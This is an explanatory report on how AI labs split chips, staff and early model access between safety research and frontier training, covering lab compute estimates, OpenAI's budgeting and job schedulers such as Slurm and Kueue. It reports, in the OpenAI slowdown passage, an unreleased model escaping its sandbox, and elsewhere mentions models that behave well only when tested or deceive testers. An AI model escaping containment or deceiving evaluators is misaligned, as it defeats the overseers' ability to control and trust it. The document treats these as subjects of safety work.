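# How AI labs divide compute and staff between safety research and frontier model training

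## What an AI lab has to divide: chips, staff and unreleased models

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best equipped include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Their research falls broadly into capability research, which aims to make models more able and includes training them, and safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking.

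Safety research and frontier model training both need AI chips, people who know how to use them, and access to unreleased models. The teams that build products and serve paying customers need them too. Labs rarely have enough for everyone, and how they divide these resources affects how fast their models improve and how much their staff know about a model's risks before it goes on sale.

### Measuring compute

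Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Engineers count it in chips or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour, so a job that occupies 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours. Chips differ a good deal in speed, which makes raw counts misleading. The usual solution is to convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute exists and who uses it, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. These figures are theoretical maximum speeds, and real jobs run slower by amounts that vary with the chip and the work.

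Labs use compute to do research, train models and run them. A frontier training run is a long job on many thousands of chips that produces a lab's next leading model. During the run, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Inference means running a finished model, whether for customers or for the lab's own staff. R&D compute is the compute used for research and training, not for serving customers.

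Safeguards are systems that check a model's use or actions while it runs, such as a classifier that reads each request and blocks those seeking help with a weapon. They need more resources as customer traffic grows. The resources a safety research project needs depend on what the researchers decide to try, so the project is much easier to postpone.

### The size of the pool

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported roughly 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, an increase of about seventeen times in two years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia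 was selling, allowing for an installation delay, and calculated how many of those chips the added power could run.

A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives nearly the same estimate for 2025 (1.64 million) but a higher one for 2024 (506,000). The fleet's present size is therefore more certain than its rate of growth. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025 by the second method, but more than quadrupled by the first.

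For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs are these:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies split their chips between the AI lab, other products such as advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Anthropic's figure is uncertain because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute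 that year. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the gap, including that Anthropic's growth came late in the year and that its chips cost less.

Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments, and a smaller part to the final training runs of released models. Safety teams are therefore likely to compete for chips with other groups' experiments more often than with a large final training run.

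Anthropic disclosed its spending in some detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its IPO. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

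### Why each allocation is a choice

Over a few years, a company with that much money can perhaps buy enough chips to avoid conflicts between teams, but the chips it has this month are mostly ones it contracted for earlier. Anthropic told investors that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on access to compute, in a market it described as "intensely competitive" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also warned that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have their own AI products and could put their own needs ahead of Anthropic's.

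Prices also suggest that compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30 percent in the price of a GPU-hour in the first months of 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that by the third quarter Anthropic was buying about half its compute, $5.0 billion of a $9.9 billion bill, under short-term commitments that cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A company would be unlikely to pay that premium on half its compute unless it needed more than its long-term contracts supplied. New deals also take time to add supply. Deliveries under the $63 billion chip lease that Anthropic announced in October 2026 start in 2027.

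When chips are scarce, safety research competes with customers for them because, to a large extent, the same chips can do both kinds of work. Anthropic has built software that distributes its workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD in several companies' clouds. Forlini likens the software to an intelligent router. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. This claim comes from one anonymous source, but the practice makes sense only if training and customer traffic can draw on the same capacity.

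A lab can't move all of its chips freely between uses. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so the same number of chips scattered over many sites won't work. Some inference runs on chips that a cloud company operates to sell access to the lab's models, and Epoch AI notes that the lab may be unable to move those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Most of the rest could in principle go to more than one use, but each chip-hour can go to only one.

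Using chips for research can cost a lab much more in lost revenue than in rent. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, 1,000 H100-equivalents cost about $1.4 million for a 30-day month. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute of all kinds. If less than a third of that compute served customers, as in the first half of the year overall, each dollar of customer-serving compute brought in more than six dollars. This is an average, and moving one more chip from research to customers would earn as much only if customers were waiting for it. When they are, running a safety or capability experiment means giving up revenue several times the cost of its compute.

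The law does not determine how a lab divides these resources either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. An executive could cite that purpose to support a larger safety budget or a larger training run. Some labs have tried to bind themselves in advance, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged a fifth of the compute it had then secured to alignment. Without such a commitment, management decides the split.

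### Staff and early access

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, a little over a sixth of what it spent on compute, Dina reported. About $1.1 billion of the personnel spending was stock-based pay, and compute cost about sixteen times as much as the rest.

A lab can rent more chips at a premium, but few engineers can keep a job running across thousands of them, and those engineers are as useful to a safety team as to a training team. Access to chips also helps a lab recruit. When Meta was rebuilding its AI effort in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and, according to Epoch AI, promised "industry-leading levels of compute" for the new lab. Researchers want to work where they can run their experiments, so a team that is short of chips may soon have trouble recruiting and keeping people.

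Unlike chips and staff, an unreleased model can be copied easily, so giving it to one team does not take it from another. But teams have limited time between a usable checkpoint and the release date, and limited chips to run the model on. Each additional person or system with access is also another route by which the model could leak. Safety researchers want early access so they can find faults before the model reaches customers. Product teams want it to prepare the launch, and capability researchers want it to decide what to change in training. All of them may also want to use the lab's strongest model as a tool for their own work.

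### What safety research uses chips for

Some safety research needs little compute. A mathematical argument needs none, and many experiments run well on small models. But small models may lack the behaviour researchers want to study. A model that cannot tell a test from real use, for example, is of little help in studying models that behave well only when tested. Large models need many chips just to be loaded. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), stored at one byte each, needs thirteen 80-gigabyte H100 chips to hold it in memory.

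Interpretability researchers often begin by running a model over a large body of text and recording its internal activity. They then train a second network to break the recordings into patterns that a person can recognise, and alter those patterns to see how the model's behaviour changes. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a sample of 10 billion tokens, recording takes 2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 700 GPU-hours on H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed. Training the second network takes additional compute, and researchers may repeat that training for every layer they study.

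Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, lets researchers create the problem they want to study. They might give a model a hidden aim and check whether colleagues can detect it, or test whether a new training method removes a bad habit or only conceals it. One run on the same 100-billion-parameter model, with a billion tokens of examples, takes about 210 GPU-hours. A single run proves little because results vary with the choice of data and with chance. A study that compares five sets of examples at four settings, with three repeats of each, needs 60 runs and about 12,600 GPU-hours.

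Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A multiple-choice test takes little compute, but a long task that requires software tools, such as breaking into a simulated company network, takes much more. Five hundred such tasks, with 20 attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, again come to 10 billion tokens. They take more chip time than the interpretability sample because a model writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Evaluators may also have to repeat the whole set for each new checkpoint as a release date approaches.

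These figures are illustrative, since public data on real projects is scarce. Even if they are ten times too low, each job is small compared with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which could supply about 42 million GPU-hours a day. A chip shortage should therefore matter most when safety researchers need to retrain a lab's largest models, or need many chips in the same week as everyone else.

Automated research agents could change those proportions. These are models that carry out a job over many steps, such as writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. An agent uses inference compute for as long as it works, and more compute for every experiment it starts. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That finding covers OpenAI's researchers in general,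 not its safety staff specifically, and growth that fast cannot continue for long. Until now, the number of experiments people can design and follow has limited how much compute a small team could use well. Agents raise that limit, so a safety team that cannot hire may ask for chips instead.

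## Who sets compute budgets and decides extra requests

Suppose a safety team at OpenAI wants to do a fine-tuning study of 60 runs, which by the estimate above takes about 12,600 GPU-hours. Nineteen chips would finish it in four weeks, and the team might have that many within its own budget. If the team needs the results by tomorrow, it needs about 1,000 chips for 13 hours, and it will almost certainly have to ask for them.

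### How a request moves through OpenAI

In 2024, leaders at the top of OpenAI's research organisation set compute budgets and decided extra requests. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between rounds, researchers with a new project could ask for flex compute, meaning chips beyond their budget. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions, and Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, passed on the refusals. Kahn's account comes from about six anonymous people who knew the work of the Superalignment team, which researched how to control future AI systems smarter than people. They said that leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. People familiar with a team whose requests were usually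 granted might have described the procedure differently.

A team that misses a budget round and doesn't get flex compute may wait up to three months. By then the checkpoint it wanted to study may be out of date, or the model may already be on sale.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described a more frequent review in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen sees the resulting compute allocation as one way to tell a research staff of about 500 what matters most. Even at ten minutes a project, one pass would take 50 hours, so they must rely heavily on summaries and on managers they trust. Researchers also lobby for GPUs, and Chen said they are very creative in the "backroom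 deals" they attempt.

By June 2026 OpenAI was concentrating its compute on fewer projects. Chen explained in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that the main roadmap includes perhaps three to five bets from each research division, and leadership assigns large blocks of compute to them directly. Managers also receive flexible pools, which they can use for projects they believe in or to adjust leadership's allocations. Unlike flex compute, a flexible pool needs no executive's approval, because the manager already holds the chips. A manager who knows the work could therefore approve the 60-run study on the same day. A request too large for the pool would still have to go to an executive.

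OpenAI divides its chips between research and products before anyone ranks research projects. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview from October 2025, that the company "almost always" puts research first when chips are short. The exceptions are temporary, such as when a new feature goes viral and research gives up some GPUs to keep it running. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said that Fidji Simo, then Altman's deputy, helped decide the split. Simo left in July 2026 but remains an adviser, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from the launch of GPT-5.5 in 2026, Brockman said compute allocation was the subject of the company's most intense internal conversations.

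Coding agents help OpenAI's researchers run more experiments, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If the same few executives have to rank more proposals, each proposal will get less of their attention.

### What putting research first means for safety

Altman's rule may not protect safety teams, because improving the models behind ChatGPT is also research. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (February 2026) cited 10 current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to those models. Several senior staff left over the change, including Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, and Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy.

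Two months earlier, Chen had said that exploration takes more compute than training the finished model, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. Both accounts can be true, because Chen was contrasting exploration with the final training run, and experiments that prepare the next ChatGPT model may well count as exploration. A long-term safety project could lose its chips to those experiments even while research as a whole still had priority over customers.

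A project can also lose priority quickly, even with the chief executive's public support. In October 2025, Altman defended Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as useful to the company's long-term research and said it would take only a small fraction of OpenAI's compute. Less than a year later, Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had cancelled Sora because a compute shortage forced the company to focus.

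*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also restricted Astra, its newest model. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and those allocated to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, according to figures in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). If the total stayed the same, Astra-class models had a little over a fifth of these GPUs before the restriction and about 9 percent afterwards. So OpenAI's leaders can move a large block of chips within a week, without waiting for a quarterly round. The figures sort chips by model, not by purpose, so they don't show how many went to safety research.

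Brockman told Stratechery in September that "so much of the compute" for Astra goes into safety and alignment. Without figures for that compute and the total, outsiders can't compare his claim with earlier years or other labs.

OpenAI's procedure may not be typical. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab share chips with their parent companies' other businesses, so executives outside the lab may decide large requests.

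### What wins chips

A review every month or two favours work that produces results at that pace. Chen told Latent Space that researchers can change the roadmap from below if they bring "cold hard evidence". A capability team can often get such evidence with little compute, by training a small model with its new method and showing a better test score. Such evidence is harder to get for a safety team looking for a hidden aim in a model. If the team finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the method may have missed the problem, and finding out which may take months of further work. Chen and Pachocki would review that project six to twelve times a year, and the team might have little to show in most of those reviews.

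Projects are also more likely to get compute if they help the next model. Ted Moskovitz, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to turn compute into better models, described how his team tests for this in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. The team weighs an experiment's cost against its benefit, and asks whether the answer would be interesting but "ultimately less useful to making Claude smarter". Results from experiments that pass go to the people who decide on the big training runs. The test makes sense for a team whose job is to improve training, and Moskovitz did not present it as Anthropic's way of judging safety research. If a lab applied it to safety proposals, it would reject some of the most valuable ones. For example, a study showing that the next Claude can deceive its testers would not make Claude smarter and might delay its release.

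Chen described three divisions at OpenAI. One handles pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge, and another handles reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason with that knowledge. The third combines alignment with post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. Each division has three to five bets, so the roadmap has nine to fifteen in total, though a single bet can cover many projects. An exploratory alignment project may therefore compete for one of three to five bets with work that ChatGPT's users would notice in the next release.

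Projects that lack early evidence need a senior person to argue for them. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are now central to its business, but Chen recalled that colleagues at first asked why the company should try something new when it already had "a machine that works". Chen credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever (then chief scientist) and others with the conviction that got the project started, and said that getting the whole company behind it still took a lot of steering. Sutskever also co-led the Superalignment team, and Kahn's sources said that nobody else on that team had the political capital to win the argument over its compute.

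The reasoning project shows that OpenAI can fund an unpopular idea for a long time, but that idea promised a much more capable model, so a sceptical executive could see the potential gain. A safety project with equally uncertain prospects may offer only the avoidance of a harm that has not happened yet, so its sponsor has to be more persuasive. OpenAI's head of safety, one possible sponsor, left in August 2026, Axios reported. Pachocki may be another. Constantin reports that he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Because he holds that view and also ranks the projects, he can do more for a safety team than most managers could.

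Some safety research gets compute because it improves the product. Moskovitz's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. It began as a safety project to stop chatbots from producing garbage, and turned out to be what made them good. Air Street Press traces the method to a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A lab that funded only work with a visible benefit to its next model might have turned the project down.

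Safety work can also get chips when a release depends on it. Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. If a lab will not release a model until it can monitor it properly, work on the monitor helps the next model as directly as any capability project does. The lab may then accept a considerable compute overhead, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. But monitoring is a safeguard, and giving it more compute does not help researchers studying problems that may appear two models from now, so a lab could devote a lot of compute to safety and still neglect exploratory safety research.

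### Four ways to divide the same chips

OpenAI now combines a central ranking with budgets that managers control. A lab could also reserve a pool of chips for safety research, or let teams buy chip time from one another at internal prices.

| Method | Who decides | Information needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central ranking | A few senior research executives | A comparable account of every project | Executives judge from summaries and favour results that are easy to explain |
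| Team budgets | Managers, within a limit from above | The value of each team's work as a whole | Teams hold on to idle chips, and none has enough for a large job |
| Internal prices | Each team, by spending credits | What a chip-hour is worth to the team | Teams with the most credits outbid the rest when chips are scarce |
| Reserved pool | Leadership fixes the size, and a safety lead picks the projects | A forecast of need and a definition of safety research | Chips sit idle, other work takes the safety label, or leadership takes the chips back |

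Central ranking is the best of these methods for assembling thousands of chips at short notice, as OpenAI's reallocation in August showed. It also makes the lab depend on the judgement of very few people. If the two people who rank the projects both undervalue a line of safety research, only someone else at the lab with chips to give can correct the mistake.

Team budgets suit small exploratory studies, because the manager knows the work and the team doesn't have to defend each failed experiment to an executive. They work poorly for large jobs. If ten teams hold 1,000 chips each, none of them can start a job that needs 3,000, although the lab has 10,000. Managers may also fill idle chips with experiments that hardly matter, because leaving them unused this quarter could mean getting fewer next quarter.

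With internal prices, each team receives credits and spends them on chip time, which costs more when demand is high. A team that can wait saves credits by running its jobs in a quiet week, and everyone can see what a project costs. OpenAI already puts a dollar value on some of its internal use. Constantin reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. But prices change people's behavior only if they pay from their own budgets.

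If product teams could bid with the revenue their chips bring in, which at Anthropic is several times the cost of the compute, a safety team that earns nothing would lose nearly every auction. Leadership could give the safety team a fixed number of credits to bid with, but then leadership would still be deciding how much compute safety gets. The team would also bear the risk of a price rise. Credits worth 100,000 GPU-hours in an ordinary month would buy only 50,000 if the price doubled before a launch, which may be when the team most needs to test the new model.

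With a reserved pool of compute, a safety team doesn't have to argue for its share again every quarter. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was in effect a promise of such a pool. The right size is hard to set because demand is uneven. A safety team might need 1,000 chips in most weeks and 10,000 in one week of each 13-week quarter, when it retrains a large model. With a pool of 1,000 chips, the retraining would take ten weeks. A pool of 10,000 would always be enough, but the team would use only 17 percent of its capacity over the quarter, which few executives would accept while other teams were waiting for chips.

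The lab could give that team an ordinary budget of 1,000 chips and reserve another 9,000 for it, lending those to other teams for the twelve weeks it doesn't need them. Little capacity would sit idle, and the team would not need a favour from an executive to run its largest experiment. The arrangement works only if the team can get the chips back in the thirteenth week, while the borrowers' jobs are still running on them. That depends on the cluster's scheduling software and on who has the authority to override it.

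## How a cluster's job queue decides what runs

A budget of 500 chips on a 10,000-chip cluster is usually a setting in the cluster's scheduler rather than 500 particular chips. The scheduler is the program that chooses which waiting jobs to start, where to run them, and which running jobs to stop when more important ones arrive. Two teams with equal budgets can get very different amounts of work done if the scheduler treats their jobs differently.

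AI labs have mostly not published their current scheduler settings. Engineers at Google and Meta have described their companies' schedulers at length, and OpenAI described its research cluster in 2021, but none of these accounts includes how a lab ranks safety jobs against training runs today. Slurm and Kubernetes, open-source systems that many clusters use, have public manuals. An outsider can learn from these sources what a scheduler's settings do, but not which settings OpenAI or Anthropic has chosen for its safety teams.

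### From submission to placement

A researcher submits a job by naming the program to run and the number and type of chips it needs. The scheduler then checks the request against the team's quota, the amount of the cluster that the team may use. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a strict version of this check, in which Google's scheduler, Borg, immediately rejected any job that exceeded its owner's quota. Google set the quotas outside Borg, as part of planning its physical capacity, and charged teams more for quota at higher priority.

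A large quota doesn't guarantee that a job will run. Every Borg user had infinite quota at priority zero, the lowest level, but Verma and colleagues note that users often couldn't use it because demand for those machines exceeded supply. At production priority, Google limited the total quota to what the cluster could supply. Many users bought more of this quota than they needed, to protect themselves against future shortages.

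*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that while a team is within its quota at Meta, its jobs keep the team's assigned priority and are guaranteed to start within a certain time. Meta's scheduler also accepts jobs that exceed the quota but gives them the lowest priority. Those jobs run on whatever chips are free, and their waiting times can be erratic.

OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) reports that, as the company's clusters grew, researchers had difficulty getting all the capacity they were allocated. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, lacked the tools for sharing a cluster fairly between competing teams. OpenAI's engineers therefore built a service that reads each team's allocation and reserves that many machines for the team. Other teams can run only low-priority jobs on those machines, so they can borrow idle capacity without negotiating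 for it.

Kueue, an add-on that manages job queues for Kubernetes, now offers similar controls to anyone. Queues in the same group can borrow one another's unused quota, as Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* explains. Administrators can also limit how much of its quota a queue lends, according to Kueue's *Cluster Queue*. A limit of zero gives the owner a guaranteed allocation, because nobody else can use the chips even when they are idle.

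Once a job passes the quota check, it joins the queue. When it reaches the front, the scheduler looks for machines with enough room, counting room occupied by less important jobs as available. Borg gave higher scores to machines where the new job would displace fewer and less important tasks. MAST compares possible placements in several regions and favours one that displaces nothing.

### How the scheduler ranks waiting jobs

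Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, gives each waiting job a score. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, from the company that develops Slurm, sets out the full formula. With the minor terms left out, it is a weighted sum:

priority = (age weight × age) + (fair-share weight × fair share) + (size weight × job size) + (service weight × service class)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the cluster's administrators choose the weights. The age factor rises while a job waits and by default reaches 1 after seven days. By default, larger jobs get a higher size factor, so a job that needs every machine scores 1 and a small evaluation scores close to 0. Administrators can reverse this so that smaller jobs score higher. They can also assign a job to a service class with a higher or lower priority.

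Fair share compares a team's recent use with its entitlement. SchedMD's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor* gives the classic formula for a top-level account:

fair share = 2^(−usage/share)

A team entitled to 5 percent of the cluster that has used 10 percent has a ratio of 2, so its factor is 2^(−2), or 0.25. If it has used only 2.5 percent, the ratio is 0.5 and the factor is about 0.71. A team that has used exactly its share gets 0.5. Since release 19.05, Slurm has used a different algorithm, Fair Tree, by default, and administrators who want the classic version have to turn it on.

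Under either factor, a team that has used more than its share moves back in the queue, but its jobs still run if the chips would otherwise be idle. Past use also counts for less over time, halving every seven days under Slurm's default settings. If the team that used 10 percent stops running jobs while the rest of the cluster stays full, its recorded use falls to 5 percent after a week and 2.5 percent after two, so its factor rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.71. An urgent week of testing before a release could therefore leave a safety team far back in the queue the following week.

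How far a team's past usage pushes its jobs back in the queue depends on the weights. HPC Wiki's *Fair-Share Scheduling in Heterogeneous Clusters (Admin Guide)* lists a real set, which its administrators call experimental: 100,000 for fair share, 20,000 for the number of GPUs and 10,000 for age, which reaches its maximum after five days. With those weights, the difference between a fair-share factor of 0.25 and one of 0.71 is about 46,000 points, while waiting adds at most 10,000, so a team that has used too much can't catch up by waiting. If the administrators swapped the age and fair-share weights, about five and a half hours of extra waiting would close the gap.

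Slurm first considers jobs that can displace others, then jobs with an advance reservation, then jobs in a higher tier of the cluster, and only then compares scores. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, has "scavenger" sections on its clusters whose jobs always rank below all others and can lose their machines at any time. A safety job in such a section would wait behind every ordinary job, even with a perfect fair-share factor.

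Meta's ranking is also strict. Staff assign each team one of seven priority levels according to business priorities, and MAST always picks a job from the highest level that has one waiting. Jobs on the same level compete on a credit score, which Choudhury and colleagues define as

credit = (age weight × waiting time, up to a cap) + (fair-share weight × (1 − the team's average use ÷ all teams' average use))

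The paper doesn't give the weights in the credit score formula. The top priority level held 3 percent of workloads and the fourth held 54 percent. A safety team on the fourth level would wait behind jobs on the three levels above it, no matter how long its own jobs had been queued, and its credit score would help it only against other teams on its level. Whoever assigns the levels would therefore affect that team's wait more than the formula does.

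Slurm also allows this kind of judgement. Users can lower the priority of their own jobs, but only privileged users can raise it.

### Why a training run needs all its chips at once

A large training run divides a model and its data among thousands of chips. After each small step the chips exchange results, and none can go on until the others have finished, so one missing chip leaves the rest idle. In OpenAI's biggest jobs in 2021, if any part failed, the whole job halted and had to restart from its last checkpoint.

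When the parts of a job must run at the same time, schedulers start all of them together or not at all, which engineers call gang scheduling. In an example from OpenAI, two experiments each request the whole cluster. Without gang scheduling, Kubernetes might start half of each, and neither could make progress while the other holds the remaining machines. OpenAI added a gang-scheduling plugin to prevent this.

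Thousands of chips seldom become free at the same moment, so to start a large run the scheduler has to either stop other jobs or leave chips empty as they become free, until there are enough. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), a paper on training with more than 9,600 GPUs, reports simulations of the second option based on records of real jobs. Reserving more than 1,200 machines for a coming run reduced the share of machines with work from 90 percent to below 50 percent. A 40-point drop on a 10,000-chip cluster would idle 4,000 chips, or 96,000 GPU-hours a day, which is more than a team with 5 percent of the cluster gets in a week.

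Short jobs can fill some of the gaps when chips are waiting for a larger job. Mesiti explains in *SA2C Tech Chats* that Slurm's scheduler may start a lower-priority job early if this doesn't delay any job ahead of it. This is called backfill. If 3,000 chips are free and a training run will claim them in six hours, a four-hour evaluation on 500 chips can start now, but a 12-hour fine-tuning run can't because it would delay the training run. The scheduler has to know roughly how long each job will take, so researchers who give accurate estimates get to use more of these gaps.

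The queue's rules can also favour big or small jobs. In Kueue's strict mode, an older job that doesn't fit blocks newer ones that would. Its best-effort mode lets the newer jobs run first, which keeps more chips busy but can leave a large job waiting while small ones keep taking the chips it needs.

Some safety work fits easily into gaps in the schedule. The interpretability recording described earlier, at about 700 GPU-hours, could run as several hundred one-hour jobs. Retraining a large model can't be split up this way, so a team that relies on gaps will tend to do studies that can, whether or not those are the most important ones. Large jobs use most of the GPU time on research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that jobs of at least 256 GPUs used more than 66 percent of GPU time on one Meta cluster and more than 52 percent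 on another, even though many jobs used a single GPU.

### How a job loses its chips and restarts

When an important job arrives and the cluster is full, the scheduler can preempt a running job, which means stopping it and giving its chips to the new one. Under Kueue's classic method, one team's job can displace another team's only if the other team is using more than its quota, according to Kueue's *Preemption*. Among the jobs it may stop, Kueue first picks those from teams over their quotas, then those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently.

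Meta's MAST also stops the lowest-priority jobs first, but among those it picks the one that has run longest, so that new jobs get some time before an interruption. A safety experiment that has been running on borrowed chips for six days would therefore be relatively safe under Kueue's rule but among the first to be stopped under MAST's. MAST also tries to stop as few jobs as possible. If a new job needs 10 GPUs and the candidates hold 4, 5 and 12, it stops only the one with 12.

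An interrupted job loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint, unless it can save first. MAST saves a checkpoint before it preempts a job. Borg was designed to warn a task before killing it, but the warning arrived only about 80 percent of the time. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a scheduler that killed jobs, which then had to restart from their last checkpoint. The engineers proposed that training programs signal the scheduler when they have just saved, so that it can stop those jobs first.

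Restarting takes time too. In tests on small jobs, *Aryl* (2022) measured an average of 63 seconds to save a job, move it to other machines and reload it. At Meta, the median time to set up a job's machines was 150 seconds, and for very large language-model jobs the whole process could take 10 minutes or more. The job also has to wait until chips are free again.

A safety team can also lose its chips when a chip fails in another team's training run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* projects that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours on average. When a large high-priority job failed on Meta's research clusters, Slurm put it back in the queue and could preempt hundreds of other jobs to restart it.

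### One week on a 10,000-chip cluster

The same nominal 5 percent share can give a safety team very different amounts of compute. A cluster of 10,000 identical GPUs can supply 1.68 million GPU-hours in a 168-hour week. *GFS* (2025) analyses records from a production cluster of similar size, with 10,365 GPUs, where low-priority jobs ran on spare capacity and often lost it.

The other teams want every chip they can get for 12 hours of each day and need only 8,500 for the rest. The safety team always has work ready and can divide it into jobs that fit the available chips. When the quiet period ends, the other teams take back the chips they need, so the safety team's jobs on those chips stop once a day.

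Jobs save a checkpoint every hour, so an interruption destroys half an hour of work on average. Restarting takes another 10 minutes. Each interruption therefore wastes an average of 40 minutes on every chip, or 67 GPU-hours for a 100-chip job. In this example, hardware never fails, and at first no other team runs low-priority jobs.

With a guaranteed allocation, the safety team has 500 chips to itself and can't use anyone else's. It gets 500 × 168 = 84,000 GPU-hours a week and loses none to preemption.

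With a quota, borrowing and preemption, the team keeps its 500 chips all week and borrows another 1,000 during the 84 quiet hours. The borrowed chips add 84,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 168,000. Losing them to preemption seven times wastes about 4,700 GPU-hours.

If the team can run jobs only at the lowest priority, it has no quota and gets no chips during busy hours. During quiet hours it gets 1,500 chips, which adds up to 126,000 GPU-hours. Losing those chips seven times wastes 7,000 GPU-hours.

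| Rule | GPU-hours received | Lost to interruptions | Useful GPU-hours | Useful if four teams share the idle chips | Useful if no chips are idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
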